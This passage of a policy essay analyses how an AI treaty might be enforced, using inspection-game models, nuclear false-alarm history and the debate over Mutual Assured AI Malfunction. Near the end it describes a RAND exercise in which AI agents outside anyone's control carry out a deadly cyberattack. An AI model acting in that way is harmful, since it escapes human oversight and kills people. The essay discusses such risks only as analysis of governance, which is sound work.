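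These numbers come from inspections of civilian plants by an international body. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), an article on what nuclear experience can teach the AI field, Panda and James McKeon distinguish such inspections from arms control verification, in which rival states judge whether the other is keeping an agreement. They find that writers on AI often don't separate the two. The difference matters for thresholds because a false alarm between rivals is much harder to treat as a bookkeeping problem.

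### How false alarms affect deterrence

The probability of a violation, taken as given so far, depends partly on how the inspectors behave. Inspection games are mathematical models of the interaction between an inspector and a state. The inspector wants to deter cheating or detect it quickly, and the state chooses whether to cheat based on what the inspector will do. The field began in the early 1960s with studies for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

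Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out a simple version. A state that cheats successfully gains d, and one that is caught loses b. A state that complies gets zero, unless a false alarm costs it f. If α is the probability of a false alarm and β the probability that an inspection misses a real violation, complying is the better choice when

−fα > −b(1 − β) + dβ

The left side is what an honest state expects to lose, and the right side is what a cheat expects to gain or lose. False alarms weaken deterrence by making honesty less attractive. Suppose the gain from cheating and the penalty are both 10, and the state loses 5 from a false alarm. With no false alarms, inspectors must detect more than half of violations to deter cheating. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent hardly changes that threshold, but a rate of 40 per cent raises it to 60 per cent.

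A second difficulty arises if the inspector can decide each time whether to inspect. If the state were certain to comply, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer not to inspect. The state could then cheat safely. Avenhaus shows that in equilibrium the state cheats with some small probability, which rises with the rate of false alarms. If detecting a violation is worth five times as much to the inspector as avoiding a false alarm, a test with 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms leaves the state with about a one in 476 chance of cheating. With 90 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, the chance is about one in 91.

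In the remedy Avenhaus describes, the inspector commits to inspecting every time and credibly announces the false-alarm rate in advance. The best rate is above zero because, in the model, a test that never gives a false alarm also never detects anything. It is the lowest rate at which the state does no worse by complying than by cheating, and the state then complies. In *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of their book on data verification, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) note that both players want to avoid false alarms and that in practice the great majority of inspected parties comply.

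This is an argument for settling an AI treaty's standard of evidence before anyone is under suspicion. A government that knows what will count against it can avoid looking guilty by accident, and can see that honesty will protect it. The argument does not extend to the dates of inspections. In a related model, Avenhaus finds that a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating if the state cannot observe when an interim inspection takes place.

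In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) show that false alarms raise the penalty needed to deter cheating when an inspector makes two surprise visits a year to a nuclear plant. By the paper's formula, if each visit has a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the penalty must be at least 36 per cent of the value of a full year of undetected cheating. If false alarms cost the operator an average of 10 per cent of that value per visit, the minimum penalty rises to 46 per cent. Avenhaus and Krieger expect the real cost to be far smaller, so they conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning the timing of their visits.

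The model's conclusion depends on what follows an alarm. In the model, a false alarm does little harm because the inspector and the operator clear up the mistake and the year continues. If an alarm could lead to an air raid, the harm would no longer be small. If the raid ended the agreement, the model would not apply at all.

### Whether an existential loss justifies acting on suspicion

Some people believe that superintelligence could kill everyone or give one state permanent control over the rest. If so, a miss would do vastly more harm than a false alarm, and the threshold would be close to zero, even if the danger were uncertain. Suppose that a violation has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, an expected loss of 800 million lives, and that bombing a data centre kills 1,000. The threshold is then about one in 800,000. A single alarm has a one in 500 chance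 of being real, which is 1,600 times the threshold. The attacker can also apologise to the victims of a mistaken raid and compensate them, whereas nobody could correct a miss.

With these numbers, however, the government should bomb all 200 sites in the example before testing any of them, because the chance that any given site starts a violation in a given month is one in 48,000, far above the threshold. Even a site that had just passed its test would be only slightly below the threshold, at about one in 950,000. Someone who accepts the premises should probably conclude that large data centres are too dangerous to permit at all. That would be a reason to negotiate a stricter treaty, and it has little to do with how to enforce this one.

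The calculation also leaves out the chance that the raid starts a war. Suppose that any raid on a nuclear-armed state, guilty or innocent, has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a war that kills a billion people. The expected death toll from war is then ten million, and the threshold rises to 1.25 per cent, six times the probability after one alarm. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the threshold is 12.5 per cent. If the raid also has only an even chance of stopping the violation, the threshold doubles to 25 per cent, and two positive tests are no longer enough. These assumptions about war and bombing, which nobody can check, have raised the threshold from one in 800,000 to one in four.

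Alarms also recur, so the government is choosing a policy for all of them. If it strikes after every alarm, it will strike about 24 times a year. If each strike carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of such a war within the year is about 21 per cent. The strikes are meant to avert a 0.5 per cent annual chance of extinction, which is a 5 per cent chance of a violation multiplied by a 10 per cent chance of extinction if one occurs. In expectation, the policy would cause more than 200 million deaths and prevent at most 40 million.

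A defender of the argument could reply that extinction is much worse than eight billion deaths, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. If that loss is large enough, it outweighs even a nuclear war that humanity survives. But a wrongful strike could itself make extinction more likely, by destroying the agreement and restarting the race. The scenario behind Gan's model assumes an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 per cent in a completed pause. On those figures, a wrongful strike that was certain to restart the race would add about 78 percentage points to the risk, while a missed violation could add at most 98. The threshold would then be at least 44 per cent. The value of the future does not change this figure, because it multiplies the harm from both errors and cancels out. If a wrongful strike had only a one in ten chance of restarting the race,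 the threshold could be as low as 7 per cent, which is still far more than a vague suspicion.

The rival can make the same calculation. If both governments strike on the slightest evidence, each can be attacked for violations it has not committed, so keeping the agreement no longer protects it. Each government would then do better to hide its data centres or to strike before the other side's next false alarm.

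High stakes justify acting on weak evidence when a mistake would do little harm. A halt of a few weeks carries little risk of war if the treaty provides for it, and it does not destroy the agreement if the accused turns out to be innocent. The existential argument supports a very low threshold for that kind of response, but not for attacks on a nuclear-armed state, because acting on a false alarm there may also lead to an existential catastrophe.

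Governments may still find it hard to keep the two apart. Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, but also that the graver a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to stop thinking about the worst case. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Panda and McKeon think fears of a rogue superintelligence, and of a rival crossing some key threshold first, play the same role in AI. A planner who prepares only for the worst case in effect treats the violation as certain, so no inspection result can change the decision. Daley expects domestic politics to add to the pressure, since opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance.

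## Nuclear launch on warning and its false alarms

Governments with nuclear weapons have planned for a much shorter deadline than an AI treaty would impose. *Launch on warning*, an American option since the late 1970s, means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before the first warhead lands. The warning systems of both superpowers have also reported attacks that nobody had launched, and declassified papers describe some of the American false alarms almost minute by minute.

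### From detection to launch

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, describes how the United States would respond to a Russian missile attack.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning officers report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under attack |
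| 4–10 | Aides reach the president, and the commander of the nuclear forces describes the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president consults advisers and decides |
| 17–22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and launch crews verify it |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
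| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The president has about seven minutes to decide whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives a similar estimate of less than ten. The last missiles leave as the first warheads arrive, so another five minutes of discussion could leave many US missiles destroyed before they launch.

The radars can check the satellites' warnings because they track solid objects instead of heat. A reflection that fools a heat sensor should not also appear on radar. But the radar reports may come as late as minute 15, when the president has two minutes left. No one can call a missile back, so President Eisenhower's planners doubted that a warning system alone could justify launching one, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records. They were less worried about sending up bombers,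 which can turn back.

### Why silos create the deadline

Missile silos cannot move, and the enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits for proof of an attack may have few land-based missiles left to respond with. This problem is often called "use it or lose it". Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary for most of the 1960s, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job. He would rather have had 10,000 missiles, so that enough would survive an attack.

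Submarines at sea remove most of the pressure to launch quickly because an attacker cannot easily find them. In Blair's timeline they start firing after the first Russian warheads have landed, and they could wait much longer. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) note that a president loses less by waiting if nuclear forces can survive an attack. The president can then demand stronger evidence before firing. Some pressure remains, since an attack could kill the president or cut communications with the submarines.

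### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning officers routinely investigate odd readings. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,850 conferences between command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, of which 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. Officers raised four to a *threat assessment conference*, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They never called a *missile attack conference*, which brings in the president. A falling rocket body set off one of the four, and missiles that a Soviet submarine crew fired in training set off another. The other two had no physical cause outside the warning system.

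On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a simulated mass Soviet attack as if it were real. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live displays for reasons nobody could explain. This account disputes the usual explanation that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

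Officers at two other command posts became suspicious of the alarm within a minute, because they received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter this account in a memo filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), and said it took under six minutes to conclude firmly that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board.

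Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that none had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote his memo much closer to the event, but he had reason to be reassuring, as did the diplomats who repeated his version to NATO allies. Washington feared the Soviet Union would use the incident to turn the allies against new missiles in Europe, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter in private, and the Soviet government found the American reply unsatisfactory.

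NORAD later built a separate site for testing software, as congressional auditors reported in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. Before that site was ready, the system failed in a different way. To check its lines to the other command posts, NORAD constantly sent them a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip did not fail again when tested, but engineers still concluded that it was to blame.

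The main alarm came on 3 June 1980 and lasted 32 minutes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2.25 a.m. in Washington, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A Pentagon screen later falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

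The sensors showed nothing, and the command posts' screens contradicted one another. Hart and Goldwater found that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. But at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the matter to a threat assessment conference, which led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. In the senators' account, he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig finds this far too generous, since NORAD had already judged the data false at 2.40.

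Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error came back. Technicians had installed software to catch it, but the software failed at first. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, although by then everybody knew the system was producing false messages. NORAD's own screens had shown nothing wrong either time, because the error arose in the equipment that sent its findings to the other command centers. NORAD then changed the format of the test message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

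Experts still disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. During one of them, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was reportedly one minute from waking the president. The National Security Archive dates this story to 1979, while Kimball (2019), head of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980, which better fits the reported hour of 3 a.m. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that he trusted the human safeguards but had lost further confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, because the same faults might have had a worse outcome during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

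### The Soviet and Russian alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The satellites had entered service that year to extend warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's heat sensor. The sun, the base and the satellite were in line at that moment, but they are guessing that the clouds were there. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a different angle.

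Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking the satellite's warnings, reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. It was a good guess, but he could not be sure until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed and had not.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month before, but the message never reached the operators, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped, because Russian planners feared that a single missile might explode high above them and blind their radars before a larger attack. The operators dismissed the threat once they saw that the rocket was heading away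 from Russia. Most accounts say this took minutes, though one Russian newspaper put the whole crisis at about half an hour.

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects very different accounts of what the Russian leadership did. Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former Russian diplomat wrote that the alarm reached the briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews. Podvig thinks it very unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later.

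The danger in both cases depends on whether Moscow would have fired on a warning alone. Podvig says its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory. If so, Petrov could probably have set off at most a preliminary command, which Chatham House describes as readying the system to pass on a launch order. Blair argued instead that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian plans as the sensors improved. The Soviet records that might settle the question are mostly closed.

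### Whether to take missiles off alert

Critics of launch on warning want to take land-based missiles off alert, for example by storing the warheads separately, so that crews would need hours or days to fire. William Odom, a White House military aide, argued in 1979 that the warnings weren't good enough to act on and that missiles fired at Soviet silos after a Soviet launch would hit empty ones. George W. Bush, as a candidate, said that high alert created unacceptable risks of accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for planners to rely less on launching under attack. Neither changed the posture as president. William Perry, who led an expert review of the 1980 alarms (Brzezinski 1980, *Missile Warning Incident*), later became Defense Secretary and then a leading critic of land-based missiles. Some strategists would scrap those missiles altogether (The Japan Times 2017).

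Defenders reply that the alert deters an attack. If the missiles might be gone before the warheads arrive, an enemy cannot count on destroying them. Ronald Reagan tried to get this benefit without a commitment to launch. Under his 1981 directive, the United States would not rely on launching on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would. But the uncertainty is only useful if a launch is really possible, so the crews, the codes and the seven-minute decision have to remain. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option and making it safer by training advisers better and making forces and communications more likely to survive. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses Hart and Goldwater's findings to argue that critics exaggerate how close the false alarms came to causing war.

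A further objection to taking missiles off alert is that, in a crisis, both sides might race to put them back on. Suppose each side needs 24 hours to make its missiles ready, and one starts six hours before the other. It will be able to fire six hours before its rival can. Each therefore has reason to start early, and each will see the other's preparations as a sign of attack. In 2010 the Obama administration gave this as a reason for keeping US missiles on alert.

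The objection is strong if a country relies mainly on land-based missiles. If it has enough submarines at sea, a six-hour advantage is worth much less, because the side that is ready first still cannot disarm the other. Whichever side of the debate is right about alert, whether a country's forces would survive an attack therefore matters more than how fast they can fire. No false alarm has led to a launch, but that does little to settle the debate, because none of the four came during a direct military confrontation, when a president would have found the warning much easier to believe.

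### What carries over to an AI treaty

American officers checked the alarms of 1979 and 1980 against another source. They could do this within a minute because engineers had already built the other sensors and connected them to the officers' screens. A violation of an AI treaty would probably unfold over weeks or months, so officials would have time to make the same kind of check. But if nobody has tracked the chips or recruited informants beforehand, an AI inspectorate could have nothing to check the alarm against.

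Any treaty that relies on declarations could have the same problem as the Norwegian rocket launch. If a government declares a large training run to the other side's foreign ministry, the declaration won't prevent a false alarm unless it reaches the analysts looking at the satellite images.

AI might also produce the alarms. Podvig notes that the operators in 1980 gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though their own sensors contradicted it. He asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling a higher command post would not have resolved their doubts if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. Treaty monitors who used AI to search satellite images or power records would have the same difficulty, but would have more time to examine the underlying data.

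The extra time can disappear if the response depends on secret access. Suppose a government has hidden code in its rival's data centre that could ruin a training run. The code works only until the rival finds it or a routine security update removes it, and a diplomatic query about the site would probably prompt the owners to search for intruders. So a government that tries mild responses first, as it should, may lose the option of sabotage. A minister who hears that the access may not last the week faces a version of "use it or lose it", even if the suspected run has months to go. If both rivals have such access, each may also have reason to strike first.

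The example of submarines suggests that a response would relieve this pressure if it still worked after the other side knew about it. Having several unrelated routes into the data centre would help somewhat. A halt that the treaty openly provides for would help more, because it would not depend on secrecy.

AI alarms also lack a natural end. Petrov knew in less than half an hour that his alarm was false, because no missile landed. If inspectors search a warehouse and find no chips, they may have searched the wrong one or arrived too late. If no powerful new model appears, the rival may have trained one and kept it secret. An innocent government could remain under suspicion for years, so the treaty would have to specify what evidence closes a case.

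AI monitors would also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. Hart and Goldwater could sort almost 4,000 conferences by cause because the officers soon knew what had caused each one. An AI inspectorate with many unresolved cases could only roughly estimate its false-alarm rate. It could improve the estimate by running its tests on sites whose contents it already knew.

### Prepared responses and automatic triggers

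A government can respond faster by preparing in advance or by letting an alarm trigger the response without a human decision. Only the second removes the chance to stop a mistaken response, but proposals for quick enforcement can easily confuse the two.

The American launch procedure is an extreme case of advance preparation. Planners have written the options, crews have rehearsed them, and Blair notes that the launch order is half the length of a tweet. But the missiles stay in their silos until the president orders a launch. A critic in the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but thought that policy should not force him to.

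In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. The National Security Archive calls it semi-automatic, since the officers still had to act. Unlike launch on warning, Perimeter waited for explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a satellite's report.

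For an AI treaty, preparation could mean settling the penalties before anyone is under suspicion, keeping inspectors on call, and building a way to halt training runs once several governments approve. An automatic trigger would instead start the halt, or even an act of sabotage, as soon as a monitoring system's estimate passed some threshold. This would save the weeks ministers spend arguing. It might also deter violators better, since they could not hope that ministers would lose their nerve.

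But an automatic trigger also acts on every false alarm. In the earlier example of 200 data centres, automatic sabotage would mean about 24 attacks a year on governments that had kept the treaty. Better software would reduce that number, but the fix that failed on 6 June 1980 is a reason not to depend on it.

Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who judge whether the country is under attack not also be responsible for the response. An AI treaty could follow the same principle by having inspectors report what they find and governments decide what to do. An automatic trigger would combine the two tasks, so any error in the finding would carry over into the response.

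A trigger is easier to justify when the response is easy to undo. Strategic Air Command's rule for starting bomber engines was close to automatic. It operated twice by mistake, and the crews switched the engines off, so the senators still thought it prudent. An alarm under an AI treaty could likewise start a halt of a few days, which would lapse unless governments voted to extend it.

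## Why mutual threats of AI sabotage reward striking first

If two rivals can sabotage each other's data centres, each has to wonder whether the other is about to do it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal to use such threats as a deterrent. It could operate without a treaty, although its supporters think agreed inspections would make it more stable.

### What MAIM proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced the idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, and they would also be in danger if its makers lost control of it. They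 would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start one.

They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

MAIM's response ladder begins with espionage to find out what the rival is doing, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. The lower rungs are meant to warn the rival and give it time to stop. Governments would announce their ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would also build data centres far from cities, learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and let each other verify what the sites are doing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks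 and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that states should not protect their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM threatens to disable an AI project before it is finished. Such sabotage is mostly *prevention*, which means attacking to stop a future threat. A government that expects sabotage also has a reason for *preemption*, which means attacking because the other side seems about to attack.

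### When fear alone is a reason to strike

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack." Two governments may both prefer peace, but if each suspects that the other might attack, each may attack to avoid being struck first. This fear is the core of *crisis instability*, and a small model shows roughly how much suspicion is enough to trigger an attack.

Let a be what it costs a government to strike first, mostly through retaliation and the risk of war. Let b be the cost of being struck first, and p the chance that the rival will strike if the government waits. Waiting costs pb on average, while striking costs a whatever the rival intended. Striking is therefore the better choice when

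p > a / b

| Situation | Cost of striking first (a) | Cost of being struck first (b) | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Backups halve the harm from an attack | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Retaliation doubles the cost of attacking | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Remote sites halve the cost of attacking | 2 | 10 | 20% |

The last row is awkward for MAIM because remote data centres make the threat of sabotage more believable, as MAIM's supporters want, but also make a mistaken attack more tempting. Remoteness would save lives in an attack, and with fewer deaths the victim might retaliate less fiercely. But if most of the harm to the victim is the loss of its position in AI, remoteness barely reduces b.

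Here p is the chance that the rival will attack. Unlike the evidence threshold, it is not directly about whether the rival is breaking a treaty. A government could be sure that its rival was complying with the treaty and still strike first, because it thought the rival was frightened enough to attack.

Even a government with a 40 per cent trigger may strike first, because each side has to allow for the other's fear. Suppose that being struck means a loss of 10, and that each government knows only that the other would lose between 1 and 9 by striking first, with every value equally likely. The other side's trigger could then be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Suppose also that each side faces a 15 per cent chance that the other will attack because of a false alarm. A government with a trigger below 15 per cent would strike out of fear, which raises the total chance of an attack to about 20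 per cent. Governments with slightly higher triggers would then strike too, raising the chance to 26 per cent. After five rounds of this reasoning the chance is 45 per cent, enough for the government in the starting case to strike, and it keeps rising until an attack is certain.

The process would never begin if the chance of a false alarm were 8 per cent, because no government has a trigger that low. It also would not begin at 15 per cent if backups had cut the harm from an attack to 5, because the lowest trigger would then be 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and few cabinets would think through every round, but two governments with the same weapons and intentions could be safe or in serious danger depending on a few percentage points of error in their warning systems.

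The model also assumes that a first strike always removes the threat. If the strike has only an even chance of success, the trigger in the starting case doubles to 80 per cent.

### What a state loses with its data centre

An attack on a data centre, unlike a strike on missile silos, leaves the victim's submarines, missiles and cyber units in place, so the victim can retaliate, including against the attacker's own data centres. Both sides may then lose their leading projects, and the side that struck first gains little.

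Striking first gives a bigger advantage if the victim's armed forces depend on the AI in that data centre, for instance to defend their networks, or if the victim can retaliate in kind only through a secret access route that the attacker can close as it strikes. Even a strike that does no immediate military harm may eventually leave the victim facing weapons it cannot resist, if the attacker's own AI project continues undamaged.

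Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that last possibility because even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before the other side noticed and acted. States can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable them. If Delaney is right, a state that lost the race could still deter an invasion, and being struck first would harm it much less than MAIM's proponents suppose. The case for preventive sabotage would also be weaker, because it rests on the same fear of total defeat.

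### Whether governments could see enough to act

MAIM requires each state to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China could know this reliably. He points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model it had built for much less than American firms were spending. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or spread over many laboratories. Spying is itself a problem, because an agency that checks on a rival's progress may also be stealing its methods.

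In Arnold's hypothetical scenario, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service. The United States mistakes this for a sign that China is racing ahead, and American sabotage starts a conflict over a project that does not exist. China might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced and so avoid sabotage. If American analysts expected that, they would have little reason to believe a truthful denial.

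He also describes a preemptive spiral. Each side expects to be attacked if it seems to its rival to be close to superintelligence, so it concludes that it had better attack first. But destroying the rival's data centres does not stop the rival from sabotaging one's own, so the spiral works only if the first strike also disables the rival's means of sabotage, or if the attacker expects to keep its lead despite retaliation.

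Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would have the same fears if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that announced escalation ladders and inspections would at least give states better information. They also say that most projections have recursive AI self-improvement taking months to years, which leaves time to respond, while critics fear it could take only days or weeks.

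This is a fair answer if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it is less convincing if the alternative is a treaty that relies on inspections and temporary halts. Under MAIM, both governments prepare sabotage in advance and leave their own projects exposed to the other's, so either could attack within hours because of a mistaken suspicion.

The critics also object that nobody knows what would trigger the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in small steps. A government could take one step after another without giving its rival a clear reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable line, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They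 have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

Vague limits can deter, but they also worry a government that has no forbidden project, because it cannot tell whether its next large training run will alarm the other side. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited attacks could show what is forbidden. But the victim would have to recognise the attack as a message and work out who had sent it.

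### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that MAIM's threat is not believable because, short of nuclear war, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. They add that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could prevent them from attacking at all. Since nobody could tell when the dangerous moment had come, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what the commentary calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restates the case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

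On the number of targets, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development depends on a few enormous sites, poorly secured laboratories and fragile supply chains. Protecting all of these would take a country so much time and effort that it might lose its lead. The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Disrupting one leading project is much easier than stopping a whole country's AI industry, but it may also cause a much shorter delay.

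Rehman and colleagues raise a second problem. A government that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. If the project is worth 10 and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of success, continuing is worth 2 on average, less the money spent, while stopping is worth nothing. The threat therefore deters only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed or brings further punishment, which makes war more likely.

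Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some governments might carry on despite the threat of sabotage, but think the threat would still be useful. It could push a rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. A rival that refused all talks and fortified its data centres would also reveal its intentions.

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur rather than its target. The 2018 US nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also observe that governments regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change once officials understand the stakes. Mutual assured destruction, they argue, would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

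In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. These were commercial sites in countries without nuclear weapons, so the attacks are poor evidence of what China and the United States would do to each other.

In his separate article, Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is considering sabotage.

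| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear deterrence may survive |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue at protected sites |

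Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, or about two dangerous confrontations for every three successes. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements.

Delaney does not conclude that MAIM is therefore a bad idea. If it succeeded, researchers would have more time to make AI safe, and the United States and China would share the future. If China did nothing, the United States might build superintelligence alone and in a hurry. Someone who thinks AI built in a hurry would almost certainly be fatal could reasonably accept a substantial risk of war to prevent it, but someone who expects nuclear war to be nearly as bad, or thinks AI is easier to make safe, should not.

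### A game model and a crisis exercise

The governments Schelling describes attack only because they are afraid. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a less hopeful case, in which sabotage benefits a country even without fear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Root begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by harming the other, although both would do better if neither did. In this game, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium both choose sabotage.

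Suppose each country gets 4 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 5 and its victim gets 1. Each country then gets one more point from sabotage than from restraint, whatever the other does.

Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike, and powerful new weapons that might follow from AGI. Each addition makes the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated rounds, because the prospect of later punishment often helps players cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that both countries share and that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

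The payoffs in such a model are assumptions, so it cannot show how likely sabotage is. But the right policy depends on which of the two games is closer to the truth. If governments would attack only out of fear, they could prevent an attack by reassuring each other. If they would gain from sabotage even when they felt safe, reassurance would not be enough, and a treaty would have to penalize sabotage or reward restraint.

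RAND ran an exercise to explore how officials might react to an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former American officials and 33 of them analysts. Over two hours, they played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

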